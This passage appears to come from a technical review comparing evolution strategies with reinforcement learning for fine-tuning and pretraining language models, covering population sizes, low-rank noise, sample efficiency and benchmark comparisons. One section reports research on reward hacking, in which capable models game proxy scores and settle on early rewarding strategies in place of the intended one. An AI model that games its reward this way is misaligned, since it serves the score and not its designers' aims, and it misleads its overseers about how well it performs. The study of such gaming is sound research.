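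*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a separate GSM8K test on 18 models, most of them with 300 perturbed copies at each of six noise sizes. The researchers scored 20 copies a second time, and on average 20% of those were experts. Because this percentage covers only the rescored copies, it does not mean that a fifth of random perturbations improve a model.

The density of experts can help explain how ES makes progress at the start of training, but not in the later stages, when almost every copy is worse than the current model. Dailey and colleagues found that larger perturbations around the untrained model made scores more variable but hardly changed their average. After 100 steps of training, larger perturbations clearly and consistently lowered the average.

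### Do larger models need smaller populations?

Ba and colleagues trained three Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K with different population sizes. After 300 updates, the smoothed training rewards were:

| Weights | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 | Gap between N = 16 and N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.4421 | 0.4935 | 0.5287 | 0.0352 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.8276 | 0.8387 | 0.8438 | 0.0051 |
| 3 billion | 0.8901 | 0.9001 | 0.9031 | 0.0030 |

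They conclude that the population needed for stable training appears to decrease as models grow. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the worst-case theory, but the larger models also had less room to differ because their rewards were already high. If the maximum reward is 1, the gap is 7.5% of the remaining room for the smallest model, 3.3% for the middle one and 3.1% for the largest. On that measure, almost all the benefit of scale appears between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The results are still good evidence that the required population does not grow in proportion to the number of weights, at least over this range.

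### Sharing work between machines

When several machines train the same model with gradients, they have to combine the gradients they compute. At two bytes per weight, one gradient for a 7-billion-weight model is 14 gigabytes. Machines running ES can exchange a few hundred bytes instead. Each starts with an identical model, adds noise generated from a known random seed to a copy, scores that copy and sends out the score. Every machine then regenerates all the noise from the seeds and makes the same update, so the models stay identical.

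This reduces communication but requires some extra computation, since with a population of 30 each machine must regenerate 210 billion random numbers per step. It also saves memory. Qiu and colleagues add and remove the noise one layer at a time, so they need temporary space for only one layer beyond the model itself. These established engineering advantages reduce the time and hardware needed for training, but not the number of responses it has to score.

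### EGGROLL and low-rank noise

A graphics chip is most efficient when it loads one matrix of weights and applies it to many inputs. Ordinary ES gives every copy a different matrix, so the chip spends much of its time moving numbers around. EGGROLL, the method that Sarkar and colleagues introduced, avoids this by building the noise from two thin matrices. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, it draws A with m rows and r columns, and B with n rows and r columns, and sets

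E = ABᵀ / √r

With r = 1 and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each copy needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The output for an input x is then

(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) A(Bᵀx)

All copies share the matrix W, so the chip can process them together and add a small correction for each. When the population was large and the model had billions of weights, this made training about 100 times faster than ordinary ES, and up to 91% as fast as running the model without training it. Each perturbation is simple, but the update adds up many of them, so it can change the matrix in far more complex ways than a single perturbation can.

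Sarkar and colleagues used ES with populations of up to 1,048,576 to train an integer-only language model from scratch. It reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a conventional Transformer trained by backpropagation (lower is better). Because the two models had different architectures and the Transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent, the result shows that ES can train such a model, but not that it is the better way to train language models from scratch.

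They also proved that the ES update approaches the true gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights, d, grows, and that the same holds for low-rank noise. Under those conditions the objective is nearly linear over the range of the perturbations, so about half of the perturbed copies should beat the current model. In the later stages of Dailey and colleagues' runs almost none did, so this theorem cannot explain why ES worked there.

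Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, found that low-rank noise hardly affects the variance of the estimates. For a matrix 4,096 wide, noise of rank r = 1 increases it by only 0.098%. But the average update is no longer exactly the gradient of the smoothed objective. The leading error term is proportional to σ²/r, where σ is the size of the perturbation, and is zero if the objective is quadratic. They constructed an artificial objective on which EGGROLL with r = 1 moves away from a maximum, though they used a very large perturbation, σ = 1.

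Their analysis also led to LOO-ROLL, an improved version of EGGROLL. EGGROLL scores each direction twice, once with the noise added and once with it subtracted. LOO-ROLL scores it once and subtracts the average score of the other copies, much as RL subtracts a baseline. It can therefore try twice as many directions with the same number of evaluations, which halves the mean squared error of the estimate. In 14 comparisons at equal running time, on models of up to 14 billion weights, LOO-ROLL was significantly better in 11 and significantly worse in none. Nine of the 11 gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On GSM8K, it gained 2.9 percentage points with 1.7 billion weights, 14.1 with 8 billion and 7.9 with 14 billion.

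Ba and colleagues likewise found no benefit on GSM8K from scoring each direction twice. Two generated responses that differ at an early token soon have little in common, which means much less of the random error in their scores cancels out.

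## The case that the objective matters more than the optimiser

The score that training raises is usually an imperfect proxy for what its designer wants. On the third view, any strong optimiser will find ways to raise the score without serving the designer's aim, so designing a better score matters more than choosing the optimiser.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the program-evolving system AlphaEvolve, describes objective gaming as common in both RL and evolutionary systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls gaming a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models. In its experiments, gaming persisted through changes to model size, credit assignment, prompts and exploration settings, but none of these changes replaced RL with another kind of search. The paper also traces the gaming to agents settling on an early rewarding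 strategy before they find the intended one, and a different optimiser might change that.

### Small perturbations and the ordinary gradient

Evolution strategies (ES) climb a smoothed version of the objective F. If F is smooth and the perturbation scale σ is small, the score of a perturbed model is approximately

F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + σ ε·∇F(θ)

The ES gradient is the average of this score multiplied by ε/σ. The first term averages to zero because the noise does. The second averages to ∇F(θ) because the entries of ε are independent with variance 1. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to σ², so with small perturbations ES climbs almost the same function as gradient ascent, including any flaws in that function.

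Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested how closely ES tracks stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the exact gradient on small random batches of data. They trained a network with 3.3 million weights to recognise handwritten digits, where backpropagation can compute the gradient that ES estimates. With 10,000 perturbations per step and σ = 0.002, the correlation between the estimate and the computed gradient was 3.9%, while the cosine formula for a linear objective gives 5.5%. After 2,000 steps, ES reached 96.99% accuracy and SGD 98.69%.

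They then ran SGD with random noise added to the gradient, setting the noise so that the gradient's correlation with the true gradient matched that of ES. The accuracy curve was almost identical to the ES curve, even in its small fluctuations. Noisy SGD runs much faster than ES, so they used it to predict how accurate ES would be after much longer training. After 40,000 steps, a correlation of 4% gave 98.39% accuracy and a correlation of 20% gave 98.99%, against 99.11% for ordinary SGD. For ES, reaching a 20% correlation took about 274,000 perturbations per step. In this experiment, the choice of method affected the computation required far more than the final accuracy.

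The equivalence depends on the size of σ. Zhang and colleagues tested it on digit recognition, which has no random environment. They expected noisier RL tasks to need a larger σ, at which ES stops behaving like a gradient estimator. With greedy decoding, σ can also be too small to give ES any signal.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart made the observation behind Goodhart's law in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. The familiar wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four mechanisms:

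- **Regressional:** the proxy equals true quality plus random error, so selecting high scores partly selects for error.
- **Extremal:** the proxy tracks quality over the usual range but fails outside it. Longer answers may be better up to a point, for example, while a reward model learns that longer is always better.
- **Causal:** the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
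- **Adversarial:** the system in training actively manipulates the proxy.

Regressional error wastes effort, but in the simplest case it does no harm. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. True quality then rises half as fast as the score and never falls. Gao and colleagues did find that true quality fell, which they attribute mainly to the extremal mechanism.

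### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. The definition doesn't depend on how an optimiser moves from one policy to another.

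Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, while the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean each room or leave it, this proxy is safe, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is not safe, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms.

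The two-room proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on both measures, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the worse behaviour gets the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. If the set of possible policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every small variation of it, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Two linear functions that rank policies differently slope in different directions, so some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if we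 consider only policies that score close to the maximum, because those also contain an open set.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. For a finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, however, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Deterministic policies form a finite set in these environments, which is why the two-room proxy could be safe at first. But the result guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and a designer's actual proxy may not be one.

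These theorems hold for every optimiser, which supports the third view but also means they cannot show that all optimisers are equally likely to game a proxy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and that their definition ignores how likely training is to reach the harmful policies. The definition also counts harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, for proxies that correlate with the true reward under an ordinary base policy. Under this definition, hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks the correlation and leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

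### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimisation against a proxy continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights to supply the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict which of two responses the gold model would score higher. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

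They compared PPO with best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n uses no gradients, but it is not evolutionary search either, because it selects once among an unchanged model's responses and builds no new candidates from the winner.

Selection still changes the output distribution, and if no two responses tie, the KL divergence from the original model has a simple formula. Rank each response by the share u of the model's responses that score below it. For a single response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, so

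KL = E[ln(nuⁿ⁻¹)] = ln n + (n − 1) E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses E[ln u] = −1/n for the best of n. For n = 30, the result is 3.40 − 0.97 = 2.43 nats, and for n = 60,000 it is only 10 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that in general this formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model gives two answers, each half of the time, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice, as with long texts.

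Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score, measured from its starting value, with two formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for RL. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at 6.25 nats and lose all its gain by 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. They warn that the RL formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxy models had a smaller β for both methods, so optimisation did less damage.

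In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. But the two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. RL's gold score at first rose less for each increase in the proxy score, then reached a higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare amounts of optimisation across methods, since a model's outputs can change in ways that affect neither score. ES may be an extreme case, because its steps are almost entirely in directions that don't improve the score. Gao and colleagues tested only one gradient-based method and one kind of selection, and did not test ES.

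The difference between the two formulas may also matter less than it seems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to results from methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

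### A limit set by the data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They treat the true quality of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy chooses among the responses using M pairwise comparisons, and may diverge from the original model by at most K nats. Its expected gain is then at most

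s √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. This limit applies to every policy, whatever method produced it. The first term limits how far a policy can concentrate on rare, excellent responses. The second arises because M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses.

Best-of-30 selection comes close to the limit if its scores are perfect. At its divergence of K = 2.43, the limit is 2.21 standard deviations and the best of 30 normal draws averages 2.04, so no other optimiser could do much better at the same divergence.

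In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights, Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that could be reached by optimising each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this score under best-of-n and 99.1% under exponential tilting, which reweights responses to match the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty. A line in ln M fitted almost as well, but lines in M and √M fitted much worse. As M grows 500-fold over this range, √(ln M) grows by only 40%.

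The similarity between the two methods favours the third view, but tilting is an idealisation. It reweighted responses the original model had already written and did not train a policy. An actual RL or ES run might reach its peak at a different point or not reach it at all.

### Choosing among equal solutions

The main reply to the third view is that different solutions often satisfy an objective equally well. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and the answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both weights equally and stops at (1, 1). ES makes similar progress on average, but its noise also raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, which doesn't change the score, so it might stop at (1.5, 0.5). For the new input (1, 0), the first model predicts 1 and the second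 predicts 1.5.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) studies this effect in linear models. When many solutions fit equally well, gradient descent on squared error provably reaches the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Changing the algorithm, or even its settings, can lead to a different solution.

A similar difference appears in language models. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, a 4-billion-weight model reached 75.1% accuracy on Countdown after 100 ES steps and 74.5% with GRPO. ES moved the weights a distance of 87.3, almost all of it sideways, compared with 1.0 for GRPO, and the two changes were nearly perpendicular. When training continued on mathematics, the model's output distribution on chemistry questions shifted by a median of 0.31 nats under ES and 0.01 under GRPO.

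A larger σ also tends to lead ES to different solutions, because ES maximises the average score of the perturbed copies. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hill whose peak has a small hole where the score is zero. At σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole, since most of its copies landed on the high ground around it. At σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge, as ordinary gradient ascent did.

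Lehman and colleagues found the same preference in networks that made a simulated humanoid walk. Among networks with similar scores, those trained by ES were much more robust to random weight changes than those trained by a genetic algorithm or by TRPO, a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO. The genetic algorithm applied the same kind of random change, so ES's robustness probably came from averaging over the altered copies. If gaming a score requires more precise weights than solving the task honestly, ES could be less prone to gaming, as Qiu and colleagues reported for concise answers, but it would favour gaming if that were the more robust strategy.

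*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that researchers should design optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the optimiser matters so much. It analyses a rule that picks weights at random from all the settings that fit the training data. If a small network could explain the data, a large network picked this way still predicts new cases well, given enough examples. A large network can imitate a small one in an enormous number of ways, so simple solutions make up most of the settings the rule can pick, and it rarely picks the bad ones. *Neural Redshift* (2024) similarly attributes the success of randomly chosen networks to their architecture.

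Both results concern models that fit labelled examples. When the score is flawed, most of the highest-scoring settings may exploit the flaw, in which case a random choice among them would usually exploit it too. An optimiser's bias towards certain solutions can help only if solutions that do the intended task score about as well as those that exploit the flaw.

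## Sample efficiency in games, robot control and language models

An optimiser that finds better solutions is of little use if it takes too many resources to run. Researchers who compare evolution strategies (ES) with reinforcement learning (RL) measure how many scored outputs and how much computation, memory and elapsed time each method needs. A method that needs little of one resource can need a lot of another.

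Sample efficiency in the strict sense is measured in scored outputs, which may be game frames, robot movements or written responses. It matters most when scoring is slow or expensive, as with human ratings or a physical robot.

Computation is the number of arithmetic operations a method performs, and a backward pass through a network takes about twice as many as a forward pass. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* estimates that GRPO uses two forward passes and one backward pass per response, equivalent to four forward passes, while ES uses one. ES can therefore score four times as many responses with the same computation. If it needs only twice as many responses as GRPO, it is less sample-efficient but uses about half the computation.

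Memory determines which chips can hold a training run. A common RL set-up stores about 16 bytes for each weight: the weight, its gradient, a high-precision copy and the optimiser's two running averages. For 7 billion weights that comes to 112 gigabytes, plus the intermediate values for backpropagation. ES can use little more than the 14 gigabytes that the model occupies. Cognizant's *Quantized Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes a version that trains models whose weights are small whole numbers, using roughly as much memory as running them. Most updates are too small to change a whole number, so the method carries the rounding errors forward until they add up to enough to change a weight.

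Comparisons with ordinary backpropagation can make methods without a backward pass look better than they are. In *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues point out that researchers usually make this comparison and leave out activation checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the rest. Panchal and colleagues found that gradient-free training saved memory but needed more computation and took longer.

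Elapsed time also depends on how well the work divides among machines. In the speed tests in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, the low-rank method EGGROLL ran at 91% of the speed of a model that was not being trained, while PPO ran at 34%. EGGROLL could therefore process about 2.7 times as much data in the same time.

### Atari games and simulated robots

Evolution strategies (ES) first became a serious rival to reinforcement learning because it was fast. In 2017 Salimans and colleagues used ES to train networks on 51 Atari games for about an hour each on 720 processor cores. They compared the results with published scores for A3C, a policy-gradient method that had trained for a day. ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28, with about the same total computation. It used 3 to 10 times as much game data as A3C, but needed only about a third as much computation per episode because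 it had no backward pass or value model.

On simulated robots, Salimans and colleagues measured how many time steps ES needed to match the performance that the RL method TRPO reached after 5 million. ES needed 0.3 times as many steps as TRPO on Swimmer and 0.58 times as many on HalfCheetah, but about 7 times as many on Hopper and 8 times as many on Walker2d.

Evolution strategies trained quickly because the work ran in parallel on many processor cores. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on 18 cores and 10 minutes on 1,440. With 80 times as many cores, training was about 66 times as fast.

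Later in 2017, Such, Madhavan and colleagues showed in *Deep Neuroevolution* that even a simple genetic algorithm could compete with ES and RL methods on Atari games. It trained networks with more than 4 million weights, varying them only by adding random noise and never combining two parents. Over 13 games, the genetic algorithm, ES and the RL method DQN each got the best score on three, and A3C got the best score on four. The genetic algorithm and ES each used a billion frames per game, while DQN used 200 million. On the humanoid, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as ES and still walked slightly less well.

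In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht searched over linear policies instead of neural networks. In a linear policy, each joint's force is a weighted sum of the sensor readings, and the humanoid's policy had only 6,392 weights. Their method, Augmented Random Search, matched the best published sample efficiency on the standard robot tasks and used at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing method. They also ran it with many random seeds and found large differences between runs, so they doubted that the handful of seeds in a typical paper could measure sample efficiency.

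A benchmark that a linear policy can solve provides little evidence about searching over millions of weights. The result is consistent with the analysis by Vemula and colleagues, in which weight search does best with few weights and long episodes.

RL has since come to need far less data. Many newer methods store every step of experience and learn from it repeatedly, while ES normally uses an episode for one update and discards it. In 2021 Ye, Liu and colleagues reported in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that their RL system, EfficientZero, exceeded median human performance across 26 Atari games after two hours of play per game, or about 400,000 frames. ES used 2,500 times as many frames in 2017. EfficientZero learns a model of each game and plans with it, so it uses much more computation per frame.

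ES's speed advantage has shrunk too. Simulators now run thousands of robots at once on a graphics chip. In *Isaac Gym* (2021), Makoviychuk and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated humanoid in about four minutes on one such chip. ES has gained from the same hardware. EGGROLL matched or beat ordinary ES on 14 of 16 more recent control and game environments. ES can also train small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to act in RL environments, although *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this takes longer.

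### Three comparisons on Countdown

Most of the direct evidence on language models comes from the number puzzle Countdown. Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on 200 puzzles and tested them on 2,000 others. Each ES run lasted 500 steps, with 30 perturbed models answering all 200 puzzles at every step, for a total of 3 million scored responses. The RL runs stopped after the same number. ES won on every model, including one with 0.5 billion weights on which RL barely improved at all. In the 2025 version of the paper, the accuracies (%) on the other six were:

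| Model | Before training | PPO | Better of two GRPO runs | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Two later studies also used 200 training puzzles and a population of 30, but reached different conclusions. Abdi and colleagues found that GRPO did better on both of their models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* found the two methods nearly level after 100 ES steps, with ES ahead after 300. The table also gives the range of GRPO scores from the 2026 revision of Qiu and colleagues' paper, which includes more RL baselines than the first version.

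| Study | Model | ES (%) | GRPO (%) | ES result taken | GRPO set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 to 31.0 | After 500 steps | Same number of scored responses as ES; some variants tuned, others on default settings |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.0 | 56.4 | At peak validation accuracy | 30 responses per puzzle; stopped when accuracy levelled off; peak reported |
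| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2 | 37.6 | At peak validation accuracy | As above |
| *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* | Qwen3 4B | 75.1 | 74.5 | After 100 steps | 8 responses per puzzle; 80 steps; no KL penalty |
| *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* | Qwen3 4B | 78.6 | 74.5 | After 300 steps | Same GRPO run |
| *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* | Llama 3.2 3B | 37.4 | 37.8 | After 100 steps | 8 responses per puzzle; no KL penalty |

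### Why the studies disagree

Three models appear in more than one study, which helps show why the results disagree. On Llama 3.2 1B, the ES scores are close, at 16.8% and 15.2%. GRPO scored at most 14.5% in the 2025 paper by Qiu and colleagues but 37.6% in the study by Abdi and colleagues, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from the RL runs.

On Llama 3.2 3B, the two studies report similar GRPO scores, 39.4% and 37.8%, but ES reached 51.6% after 500 steps in one and only 37.4% after 100 steps in the other. The obvious explanation is that the shorter run stopped too early, although the studies also used different prompts and perturbation scales.

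On Qwen2.5 1.5B, Abdi and colleagues got higher scores than Qiu and colleagues with both methods. They used the same ES code and main settings but made two changes. They put the prompts into the chat format the model had learned in earlier training, which raised the ES score on this model and task but made almost no difference elsewhere. They also switched to a 16-bit number format with finer spacing. An ES step moves a typical weight by about α/√N, or 0.00009. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, neighbouring numbers are 0.00012 apart in the coarser format and 0.000015 apart in the finer one, so the coarser format can round much of a step away.

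The RL software and its settings seem to matter even more. In their 2026 revision, Qiu and colleagues tuned one set of RL baselines and ran another on the default settings of VERL, a widely used RL library. The best GRPO score on Qwen2.5 1.5B was 31.0%, more than double the best in the 2025 version, although the model and task were the same. Abdi and colleagues also used VERL, and scored higher with one group of GRPO settings throughout than Qiu and colleagues had after tuning for each model separately.

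For each model, Qiu and colleagues tuned RL over only four combinations of settings, pairing two learning rates, ten times apart, with two weights for the KL penalty. They noted that RL made little progress unless these settings were right. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* reports a search over four learning rates for RL, with the penalty switched off. It also reports a search over three perturbation scales for ES, although Qiu and colleagues had needed only one set of ES settings.

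All three studies used 200 training puzzles, so the size of the training set cannot explain their disagreement, but it does limit what they show. In the runs by Qiu and colleagues, the model answered each puzzle 15,000 times. GRPO learns nothing from a puzzle once every response to it is correct, so a small training set may run out of useful puzzles sooner than a large one. None of the three studies tested this by varying the number of puzzles.

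The scores also depend on which result is reported. Qiu and colleagues reported ES after a fixed number of steps. Abdi and colleagues reported the highest validation accuracy during training, which is likely to be a little too high because the best of many measurements usually includes some luck. They did this for both methods, so it should distort the gap between the methods less than it distorts either score.

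Differences of a few points may be noise. With 2,000 test puzzles, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1 point, so ES's 0.6-point lead after 100 steps on Qwen3 4B could easily be due to chance. Random seeds add more variation. Over three seeds, ES averaged 74.5% with a standard deviation of 0.7, and GRPO averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 4.9. Even the untrained model's average accuracy on mathematics varied, from 61.4% in the ES runs to 66.2% in the GRPO runs.

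### Counting the scored responses

In 2025 Qiu and colleagues claimed that in most cases ES needed less than 20% of the scored responses that RL needed to reach the same accuracy. This ratio depends heavily on how well RL does. If RL levels off at 15% accuracy and ES goes on to reach 37%, ES will pass 15% early in its run and look very efficient. If RL had reached 56%, ES would never have matched it and the ratio could not be calculated. A badly tuned RL run therefore makes ES look more sample-efficient as well as more accurate.

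The abstract of the 2026 version no longer lists sample efficiency among the advantages of evolution strategies. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, still listed it in *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (February 2026).

The runs on Qwen3 4B point the other way. GRPO took 80 steps with about 63 puzzles and 8 responses to each, or 40,320 responses in all. ES scored 6,000 responses per step, so it used 600,000 in 100 steps and 1.8 million in 300:

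| Training run | Scored responses | Computation relative to GRPO | Countdown accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 80 steps | 40,320 | 1 | 74.5% |
| ES, 100 steps | 600,000 | 3.7 | 75.1% |
| ES, 300 steps | 1,800,000 | 11.2 | 78.6% |

ES used 15 times as many responses as GRPO to reach about the same accuracy. It may have reached that accuracy before step 100, but it would have had to do so within seven steps to match GRPO's sample efficiency. ES might also need fewer responses if each perturbed model answered only some of the puzzles. Running ES for another 200 steps raised its accuracy by a further 3.5 points, but the comparison doesn't show whether GRPO would have gained as much from a longer run.

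Abdi and colleagues used 30 responses per prompt for both ES and GRPO, so each step used about the same number of scored responses. ES reached its peak in a similar number of steps to GRPO on three tasks, but not on Countdown. GRPO divided each batch of 200 prompts into groups of 32, so it made six or seven weight updates from about as many responses as ES used for one.

These results favour GRPO when scored responses are scarce. Evidence for the opposite conclusion comes mainly from comparisons with weak RL baselines. However, all the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, and most of the evidence comes from a single kind of puzzle.

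ES can still be faster in elapsed time. Sarkar and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with EGGROLL and with GRPO, using the same hardware for the same number of hours. EGGROLL reached 35% and GRPO 23%. Because EGGROLL avoids the memory demands of backpropagation, it could generate 1,024 responses at once on each GPU, against 32 for GRPO. It could therefore reach a given score sooner even if it needed many more responses.

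### Mathematics and other reasoning tasks

The results on mathematics are closer than those on Countdown. Besides GSM8K, the benchmarks are MATH, a set of competition problems, and OlympiadBench, which is harder. The accuracies (%) were:

| Study and model | Benchmark | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| | MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| | OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 |
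| Abdi and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| | MATH | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| | OlympiadBench | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Qwen3 4B | MATH, 100 ES steps | 72.4 | 68.8 |
| | MATH, 300 ES steps | 74.0 | 68.8 |

GRPO mostly scored higher than ES in the runs by Abdi and colleagues. ES led on Qwen3 4B, where it used much more computation. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points because the test has 500 problems. In the same study, ES was ahead after 300 steps on chemistry questions (76.5% against 74.9%) and on yes-or-no reading questions (88.1% against 86.6%). After 100 steps, ES was behind on chemistry, with 68.1%.

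For their 2026 revision, Qiu and colleagues used ES to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH data. They compared the trained model with three published RL systems, SimpleRL-Zero, OpenReasoner-Zero and Oat-Zero, on five benchmarks, and described the result as competitive. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment in which one team runs both methods, because the developers of the RL systems chose their own data and training budgets.

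Qiu and colleagues also used benchmark scores to choose which ES models to present. One, from step 336, had a high average over the benchmarks. Another, from step 192, had the best score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. They made a third by training the model from step 160 for ten more steps at half the usual learning rate. They had no separate validation set and followed common practice, but choosing models by their test scores tends to inflate those scores.

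ES can also use an enormous number of samples to achieve a large improvement. Qiu and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B on small Sudoku puzzles from 2% to 66.5%. At each of 2,500 steps, they scored 32 perturbed models on 800 puzzles, for a total of 64 million responses. They did not run RL on the same puzzles, so it is unclear whether RL would have needed fewer.

### Pretraining without backpropagation

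Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, is the hardest test for gradient-free methods. The model learns to predict the next token in ordinary text, and its loss measures how far its predictions are from the tokens that follow. Backpropagation can compute the exact gradient of this loss, without having to estimate it from rewards.

Sarkar and colleagues found that ES needed large populations for pretraining, and concluded that methods which try only one random direction per step were unsuitable. The choice of ES variant also matters a good deal. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (2026) compares several at about 150 hours of GPU time. EGGROLL reached a loss of 2.21 nats per byte of text, and SPSA, an older method that tests each random direction forwards and backwards, reached between 2.00 and 2.11. The best result was 1.76, from a method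 that divides the weights into shards. Perturbing fewer weights at a time should make the gradient estimate more accurate.

Dahal, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Dust*, avoid perturbing most of the weights at all. They add noise to activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes for each token. Most of a transformer's weights belong to linear layers, which compute an output h = Wx from an input x. For such a layer, Dust works as follows:

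1. Add random noise ξ, multiplied by a small number σ, to the layer's output at every token, drawing new noise for each one.
2. Measure how much the noise changes the loss at that token.
3. Multiply the noise by the change in loss and average over many draws. This estimates g, the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output.
4. Multiply g by the layer's input to obtain the slope for every weight in W.

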